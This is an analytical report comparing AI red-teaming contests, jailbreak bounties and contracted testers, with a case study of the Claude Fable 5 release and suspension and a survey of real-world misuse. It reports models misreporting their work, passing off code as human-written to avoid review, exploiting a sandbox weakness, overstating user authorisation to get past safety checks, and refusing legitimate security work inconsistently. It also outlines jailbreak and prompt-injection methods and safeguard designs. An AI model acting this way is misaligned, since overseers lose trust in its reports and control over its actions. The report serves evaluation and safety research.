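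Five people tied for the lead in 2025 with 924 "unique breaks" each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means a new combination of model and scenario, as the prize categories suggest, each of the five broke about 95% of the combinations in the contest. Only 161 entrants won any money.

These figures can support either side. Fifty well-chosen testers could have produced most of the successes, as people who favour limited access would expect. But the organisers didn't know beforehand which 50 to choose, and found out by letting anyone enter. Contests are therefore also a way to recruit testers. In 2025 the ten best entrants won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI, so some of the next contracted testers may come from the public.

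### How far to trust a success rate

Automated judges make mistakes that contest entrants have a reason to exploit. In one 2025 scenario, the agent was not allowed to write French. An entrant passed the judge's check by getting the agent to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes other cases that technically met the criteria but did not fit their purpose, some through loopholes the organisers had not foreseen. Its estimates of how well attacks transfer to other models therefore use a stricter judge than the contest did.

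A genuinely successful attack may also fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The contest tested each attack only once per model, so an attack with a 10% chance of working could count as a success or a failure depending on luck.

Neither contest measures the danger to a customer. In the later one, entrants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would usually have to guess. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off extra filters where possible. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study attacks that take several turns.

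The contest also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, whose model came first, proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the paper. The co-authors include staff from OpenAI and Meta but none from Google, whose model came last. Entrants saw only made-up names for the models, assigned differently for each person, so it would have been hard for them to favour one company. Bias in the choice of scenarios is harder to check.

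Developers learn the most from attacks that beat a strong model. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an Alibaba model and one of the weaker entrants, worked on Opus 4.5. A contest with only weak models would therefore produce many successful attacks that are of little use to the developer of a strong model.

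The findings also go out of date. In 2025, replaying a selection of that year's attacks made most models break their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. By June 2026, Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks, and Anthropic stopped using them as its main measure of resistance to prompt injection. Human contests help because entrants invent new attacks for new defences, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but developers have to keep holding new contests.

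### Bounties for one severe failure

Most contests reward many small successes, but a bounty can offer a large sum for a single severe one. Anthropic tried this with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a bounty for breaking a prototype. Anthropic then put a revised system online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it.

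| | Paid bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests | A revised version that refused far fewer |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, with open entry |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak | Pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons |
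| Payment | Up to $15,000 | No prize at first; $55,000 in the end |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The two results don't establish that the public found what invited experts had missed. Anthropic changed the system between the bounty and the demonstration, partly to make it less strict, and a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let more harmful ones through. The questions and rewards also differed, and entrants to the demonstration could have learned from the published account of the bounty.

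Even if everything else had been the same, the difference between finding no universal jailbreaks and finding one is very small. If they turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours of effort, a 3,000-hour bounty would find none about 44% of the time. To learn whether open entry helps, a developer would have to give the same version of a model to invited experts and to the public, with the same task and prizes, and repeat this for several models.

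Three thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak was good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but not that the next version would be. A developer that loosens a safeguard after a bounty therefore needs to test it again.

OpenAI has used a similar design for biological risks. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to use a single universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. It offered the same sums for GPT-5 later that summer. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

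A prize for the first universal jailbreak concentrates effort on the failure that matters most, but it gives participants little reason to report a partial one. Someone who gets past the safeguards on seven questions out of ten may prefer to keep the method secret and continue trying. Paying only the first finder also discourages anyone who expects to come second. These rules make sense if the developer mainly wants to know whether a universal jailbreak exists, but less sense if it wants to know how many there are.

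Anthropic's live bounty for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, was closer to a contest. The results appear in the *System Card* (2026), the safety document Anthropic published with the model in June. For a week, experienced red teamers competed for prizes by attacking a set of models with prompt injections in 11 new scenarios. They did not know which model was which, and each could claim only one success per model in each scenario, so after a success they had a reason to try a different model or scenario.

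Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 5's predecessor, 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 14.29% for the weakest model. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while rivals ran as their customers would get them, which if anything should have favoured the rivals. The text does not give the number of participants, the number of attacks or the amount won, so readers cannot work out what the bounty cost per finding.

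### What contracted testers add

AISI has measured what contracted testers' expertise can achieve by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that it had found one in every system it had tested. For questions about biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes of expert effort on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

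That is roughly a 40-fold increase, which suggests that developers can make their safeguards much harder to break. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI found that protection varied widely between companies and types of misuse. Seven hours is also less than one working day, so a developer might reasonably consider it good protection against a curious teenager but poor protection against a determined group.

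The public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers took about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak, more than 500 times the seven hours AISI took. The systems and tasks were too different for this comparison to measure AISI's skill. But it fits the general argument for using chosen testers, because a crowd spends many of its hours learning the basics and repeating what others have tried.

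Anthropic's results show that one testing channel can miss what another finds. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tied for first place in the live bounty. Anthropic also tested both models in 129 browser environments against attacks from professional red teamers. With the safeguards off and the models reasoning before they answered, the attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

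Opus and Sonnet looked identical in the bounty but differed by a factor of more than 30 when professionals tested them. A developer with only the bounty results would have had no reason to worry more about Opus. The gap does not show that the professionals were better than the bounty hunters, because the tasks were different and Anthropic had selected environments in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack. In ten tries at each of 129 environments with its newer browser safeguards on, Anthropic recorded one successful attack against Opus and none against Sonnet.

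The main drawback of contracted testing is that expert time is scarce, and developers tend to save it for their most capable models. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on biological risk for Sonnet 5 and relied on automated tests, because the model could do no more than earlier ones. Rationing experts this way is reasonable if the concern is a new and catastrophic ability, but less so for faults that have little to do with capability, since a cheaper model can give just as many people bad medical advice.

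### Tone, dependence and slow harms

Contests and bounties need a rule for quickly deciding who has won. Software can check whether an agent deleted a file, and an expert can check whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Contests and bounties therefore work best for severe failures that an organiser can describe in advance. They are less suited to finding a chatbot that gradually makes someone more isolated, because there is no clear point at which a tester has demonstrated the failure.

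Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask what the developer did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. They object to treating red teaming as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. A leaderboard of successful attacks encourages that kind of hunt. They also point out that working with harmful material can affect testers' mental health. Recruiting more testers exposes more people to that risk.

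Organisers can widen the search a little by paying people to find cases where a model is too cautious, as well as cases where it is too compliant. In its 2025 contest, Gray Swan set aside $10,000, about 6% of the prize money, for cases in which a model refused a harmless request. It offered $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most, and the examples had to be meaningfully different from one another.

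Complaints about tone mostly come from people trying to use the model, since few red teamers would have any reason to report that a chatbot felt cold. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave early versions to its staff and to some outside users. They reported that the model was preachy, refused too much, hedged on factual questions and was cooler than its predecessor in personal conversations. Outside users also noticed that it sometimes made up facts and looked for ways around restrictions when a tool was deliberately unavailable. None of these complaints was entirely new to Anthropic, and some did not match its measurements.

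Developers can test for some early signs of dependence. In scripted conversations about mental health, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less likely than its predecessor to promise a user that it would always be there or to ask the user to come back. In similar tests, it was slightly more likely to bring up figures such as body mass index with people who had disclosed an eating disorder. These tests take minutes and give useful information about how the model behaves in a conversation, but they don't show whether people come to depend on it over several weeks.

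A developer could contract volunteers for a trial long enough to find out, and pay them for their time rather than for each failure they find. Such a trial would probably delay a release longer than developers have recently been willing to wait.

### What stays unpublished

All these comparisons rest on what companies and institutes have chosen to publish. A developer has much more reason to announce that 183 people failed to break its safeguards than that a contractor broke them quickly. If developers hold back embarrassing results, testers find more failures than have been published, and models look safer than they are.

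Published findings can also make testers look more productive than they are. A security company attracts customers by publishing successful attacks, and it gains little from describing a month in which its staff found nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, so adding up published findings is a poor way to estimate how much these channels catch.

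Contests suffer less from this problem because organisers announce them beforehand and usually publish the number of attempts. But in 2025 Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request. Attacks on these seven succeeded between 2.99% and 4.64% of the time, which put them in the middle of the table, so they were not the worst performers. Still, those developers' customers cannot tell how well the product they use held up.

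Sharing some details only in private lets developers fix their products without giving attackers a collection of working methods. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks from the later contest. All were against one Qwen model, and none worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything.

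But a developer can keep methods secret and still publish totals. It could announce each bounty or contract before it begins, and later publish how many people took part, how long they worked and how many serious failures they found. Anthropic already publishes some unflattering results, including the 31.5% success rate against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms make this harder for its biology bounties, because a bounty hunter who finds something cannot even say so publicly unless the company agrees.

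Totals would still not show what share of the failures testers had caught. One way to estimate this is to have two groups attack the same model separately and count the faults that both find. Suppose a contracted team finds 20 faults and bounty hunters find 30, with 15 found by both. The team has caught half of what the hunters found, so if the two searches were independent, it has probably caught about half of all the faults. That puts the total at around 40 and leaves about five that neither group found. But both groups will find the easy faults first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what remains too low. The estimate also leaves out anything that neither group was looking for, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely person after three months.

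## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: limited access followed by general release

The closest thing to a direct comparison between chosen testers and the public took place in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations in April. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and had to switch it off less than four days later.

The limited and general releases differed in more than who had access. Fable 5 runs on a newer model than Mythos Preview and has safeguards that Preview lacked. (Mythos 5 is the same newer model with fewer safeguards.) A failure found only in June may therefore have been absent in April.

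### What the partners found

Anthropic called the limited phase Project Glasswing. The partners it announced on 7 April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic asked them to use the model to defend important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a later group of about 150 on 2 June, and that group had at most a week before Fable came out.

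As Anthropic had asked, the partners looked for flaws in their own software, and in the first month or so they found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). None of these was a failure of the model, and nobody had asked the partners to look for model failures.

They still found at least one. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model sometimes refused legitimate security work, but did so inconsistently. It once declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after a change unrelated to the code. The same request could get different answers on different runs. Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were not a sufficient safeguard by themselves, and that any similar model on general release would need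 additional ones. Anthropic had warned since April that a broad release would be dangerous, so this finding probably confirmed its plans more than it changed them.

The limited phase also showed how often the model was wrong. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms checked most of the 1,752 findings it rated as serious. Of those checked, about 9% weren't real flaws, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Such errors waste maintainers' time, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

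The fifty partners may have privately reported other failures during their two months with Preview. But Preview lacked Fable's safeguards, the part of Fable that mattered most in June, so the partners couldn't have found a way past them. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Preview. It released Fable 18 days later, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

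### What Anthropic knew before the release

Other people did test the newer model and its safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 system card lists several failures that staff found while using Mythos 5 for their own work. The model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, and claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't. It also tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In standard tests, it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its chat product.

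Specialists noticed problems that an ordinary user would have missed. Chemists who tested a version without safeguards found that it gave quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. The chemists could tell the difference only by recalculating the quantities independently.

Outside testers spent most of their effort attacking the safeguards against hacking. In these safeguards, a probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious exchanges, then a separate AI model decides whether to block them. When a request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead in most of Anthropic's products. Testers tried to get past the safeguards on tasks such as writing ransomware or exploiting a known flaw. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually do, so if a tester failed, the cause was probably the safeguards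 rather than the model's lack of ability.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
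| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One working attack on a Firefox flaw, and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answer to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

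Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours looking for one (Quartz, 2026).

That result is weaker than it sounds. Participants spent the 1,000 hours of bounty work on Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable's. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so few can have been elaborate. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

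The private bounty targeted Fable, but it was too small to reveal much. If its participants had succeeded as often as those in the public bounty, about once in 50,000 attempts, the chance of any success in 2,000 submissions would have been only 4%.

The unnamed partner tried 30 known jailbreaks and none worked, but AISI developed its own within hours. AISI warned that this time did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test. AISI was still working when Fable came out. Anthropic released the model knowing that experts could get past its safeguards for some requests. It said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red teams, but not to be perfect.

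### The first complaints

The earliest objections to Fable were about AI development rather than hacking. Anthropic had set the model to give weaker help when it detected work on building advanced AI, such as the systems for training large models. Users who asked about hacking or biology got a notice when a weaker model took over, but those who asked about AI development got no notice. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

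Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers began to object within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the limits visible. The revised safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

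Users learned about the limits from a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card rather than by using the model, so this is less clearly a success for broad release than it first appears. Use alone might not have revealed the limits for a long time, since the model still gave an answer and nobody could tell what a better one would have looked like. If Anthropic had shown the system card to a few dozen independent AI researchers in May, it would probably have heard the same objections. Glasswing's partners were less likely to raise them because they were looking for flaws in software.

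Anthropic intended the limits, so they were not quite a failure in the sense used so far. But a researcher who relied on a weakened answer could still have lost days of work.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots and said he had got it to give useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic accepted that people can get around nearly any model's own refusals, but said that this does not switch off the separate systems that guard against the worst uses.

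Anthropic was judging its own product, and screenshots are poor evidence for either side. Three weeks before the launch, Cloudflare had described how a model's own refusals aren't reliable. If Anthropic's account is right, the public rediscovered the same kind of weakness.

### Amazon's report and the suspension

The release ended because researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

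Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 that afternoon, the White House sent a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July.

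People who saw the evidence disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic thought the method gave access to routine defensive work, which Fable blocked only because the company had set its safeguards to refuse many probably harmless requests.

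Officials treated the report as evidence of a national security threat. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

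Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they did not already have, but it is weaker evidence about how far the method reached. Testing that would require trying the method on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve, and the published comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon reported. Officials who had the report for a single day could reasonably have worried that the method reached further. But they later lifted the controls after Anthropic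 trained a new classifier against this particular behaviour, which suggests they did not think the safeguards as a whole were weak. Anthropic also says that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### Whether Amazon could have found it earlier

Amazon was not an ordinary member of the public, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud division had been a Glasswing partner from the first day. Through that partnership it had had access to Mythos Preview for two months, but that model had no extra safeguards to bypass.

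Anthropic's system card does not name Amazon among those who tested Fable's safeguards before launch, though it leaves one partner unnamed. If Amazon had not seen the safeguards before 9 June, its researchers needed at most two and a half days to find the bypass and take it to the government. Finding it did not require millions of conversations. If Anthropic had briefly given the same researchers access to the final safeguards before release, they would probably have found the bypass then.

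This supports the case for chosen testers, but only in principle. The testers Anthropic chose either missed this bypass or thought it too minor to report. The bounties rewarded people for completing harmful tasks, so someone who got the model to do routine defensive work would have won nothing. AISI's testers, however, had already obtained answers about finding and exploiting software flaws, the same general subject as Amazon's report.

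The main effect of broad release may therefore have been to change who acted on the findings, rather than to add to what Anthropic knew. The launch went ahead after AISI told Anthropic about the jailbreak it had found, but Fable was unavailable within a day after Amazon alerted the White House. A partner that finds a problem under limited access will usually tell the developer first, and the developer then decides whether it matters.

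### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the AI industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners to grade jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale scores each jailbreak separately on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
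| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | For how many tasks or targets does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known method into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
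| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the initial scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

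Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. One that led a model to find it today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything that Fable did, so the bypass would presumably get level 0. The scale therefore has Anthropic's side of the argument built into it. That doesn't make it wrong, since harm depends on what attackers gain. But the first score depends on which outputs the finder collected. Someone who stops after three easy examples could get a zero for a method that would also have worked on hard ones. The score also falls whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even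 though the safeguard being assessed has not improved.

The fourth measure is the most relevant to the choice between testers and the public. The same jailbreak is less serious on this scale if a trusted tester finds it and keeps it private than if somebody posts it online. That is sensible as long as nobody else finds it. The draft partly accounts for the risk that others will find it by giving a full score to a method so easy to find that it is effectively public.

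### After Fable returned

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports its HackerOne programme for Fable has received or how serious they were, so the programme can't yet show whether open reporting finds more than invited testing.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, provides more evidence. Anthropic's system card for it reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. If "critical" means the same as it does on the draft scale, jailbreaks could still exist at any lower level, including the one just below. The card also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic measured these on a sample of requests that people had sent to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it did not need Fable's own users.

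Fable 5.1 also allows everyone to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work with. In June, the government had stopped Fable 5 over a method of getting it to find software flaws. By September, less than three months later, Anthropic was deliberately allowing much of that work, including some that had looked like a safeguard failure.

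Chosen testers and staff found other faults in Mythos 5.1. An outside partner saw it use a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, and Anthropic rated this as low in severity. While monitoring its own use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. A company whose staff run AI agents all day can collect enough responses to find faults that rare without releasing the model.

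## How real malicious users differ from recruited attackers

A contest entrant or bounty hunter usually stops once the model gives an answer that the rules forbid, whereas a criminal continues until the fraud makes money or the intrusion succeeds, and may never need a forbidden answer. Safeguards that work well against recruited attackers may therefore do little to stop criminals.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that lured men in Indonesia to a fake dating service. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and produce daily reports on how much they hoped to take from each victim. A second Cambodian group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Most red-teaming contests would give no points for getting a model to write an advertisement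 or translate a message.

Influence operations can need even less from a model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian ChatGPT accounts involved in a campaign in Latin America. The accounts were used mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

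Weapons developers keep asking a model for help after the weapon's software is written, which is where a red-teamer without a weapon to test would stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

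### Money, patience and secrecy

OpenAI's top prize for a universal biology jailbreak was $25,000, while one Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same criminal later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Anthropic also reports that some groups try to access restricted models through outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so each new tester gives attackers another possible way in.

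Real attackers can also take more time. One activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using AI access that other customers were unknowingly paying for. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. By contrast, attempts in the public bounty before Fable 5's launch averaged 36 seconds each.

Malicious users vary widely in their skills outside AI. Some of the people Anthropic banned had laboratories or years of experience with weapons hardware. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. So hiring better hackers would correct only part of the difference. Many real offenders also have things a hired hacker lacks, such as victims, stolen passwords, staff and buyers.

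Malicious users also have more reason to hide than red-teamers, who have permission and lose nothing by being noticed. Yet some are careless: one Cambodian scam worker gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked ChatGPT for tax advice, and Iranian propagandists told Claude which institutions they worked for. A ban may not frighten people who can quickly open new accounts.

Recruited attackers hand over their methods because the developer pays them to, while criminals have reason to keep a working method to themselves or sell it. But the two groups overlap. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. A bounty can attract such a person, but it gives them no reason to report a method that would earn them more elsewhere.

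### Four operations and how Anthropic noticed them

The best-known case is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The attackers picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator took two to ten minutes to review and approve the attack.

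The attackers' software divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Claude also hindered the attackers by exaggerating and sometimes inventing findings, so they had to check its results.

Tests had given some warning. When Anthropic announced the campaign, it said its evaluations had shown hacking abilities doubling in six months. It had expected attackers to use these abilities more, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. The evaluations had measured what the model could do, which is different from predicting how a spy agency would organise the work.

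The table compares this campaign with three operations from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | What the users did | Whether earlier tests covered it | How Anthropic noticed | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Spied on about 30 organisations | Partly: tests had measured hacking ability | Sustained activity | Start date not published; Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts |
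| Platform for virologists | Sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Probably: Anthropic already had a filter for dangerous biology | The filter blocked the request, and staff investigated | Start date not published; the operator was back within days of the May 2026 bans |
| Drone swarm | Wrote software for drones that could choose and attack human targets | Unclear: Anthropic developed new tests of weapons work alongside its report | An internal search for weapons work | From mid-May 2026 until August at the latest |
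| Fake dating apps | Used more than 4,700 AI personas to deceive at least 25,000 people | Not stated | Not stated | At least two weeks in April 2026 |

The virology case shows that a safeguard can block requests without stopping the work behind them. Anthropic's filter blocked every exchange about the grant application, which a red team would have counted as a pass. The investigation then led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers or reports from it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

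Threat reports seldom include the date misuse began. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether broad release exposes an attacker in a day or in half a year. A developer would want to compare that time with the length of a private test.

### What a single request can reveal

Testers can anticipate openly harmful requests, and models now refuse most of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers whose openly malicious requests its models consistently refused. The hackers got help mainly with tasks that were otherwise harmless, such as fixing code, and probably used the results to cause harm elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities.

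Testers can also anticipate that someone will split a harmful project into smaller requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building surveillance software, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the work came in smaller parts. A red team could measure this difference before release by attempting the same project both ways. It would need to judge the finished software, since each reply might look acceptable on its own.

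Ordinary tests could also have caught part of the dating-app case. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character anyway. Some of these conversations involved users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A tester pretending to be a sick and lonely user could have found this failure quickly.

The fraud itself was much harder to see. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no exchange showed that customers believed they were paying to talk to a person. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks, and reading them one at a time would not have exposed the scheme.

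The requests in other operations looked just as ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers, apparently to get restricted goods to Russian defence customers. Anthropic calls each of these requests "individually mundane". OpenAI found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each kept to a narrow job, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a server. The accounts were active in the same short periods, and their work overlapped with what a security company had reported about attacks against embassies in South Korea.

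Sometimes the best evidence of misuse is outside the developer's records. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Someone watching the sites would easily notice this pattern, which can't be seen in any single prompt. In another case, an outside research group tipped Anthropic off about a Russian operation that supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic.

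To find this kind of failure, a red team would have to run an entire operation and see whether the developer's analysts noticed. Cleverer prompts wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with the replies. Tools for analysing conversations in bulk can help the analysts, but simple filters can flag the wrong people. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. If both groups paste in the same messages, a filter that looks for those messages could mostly flag potential victims.

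### What banned accounts used the model for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give figures on real attackers that a developer could compare with a red team's work. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage.

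The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, whereas a contest task usually ends with one broken rule. About 69% of the users wanted help building tools, mostly malware. Only 54 users, or 6.5% of the total, used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, but some of that gap exists because the score gives more weight to harmful activities of this sort.

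Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques a user employed was a good guide to risk. The correlation between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its software let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A red team that tests each technique separately could try all 30 without discovering how dangerous they were in combination.

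The study contains no red-team prompts, so it can't measure how much recruited attackers differ from real ones. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to classify, which probably leaves out accounts whose activity was vaguest or best hidden.

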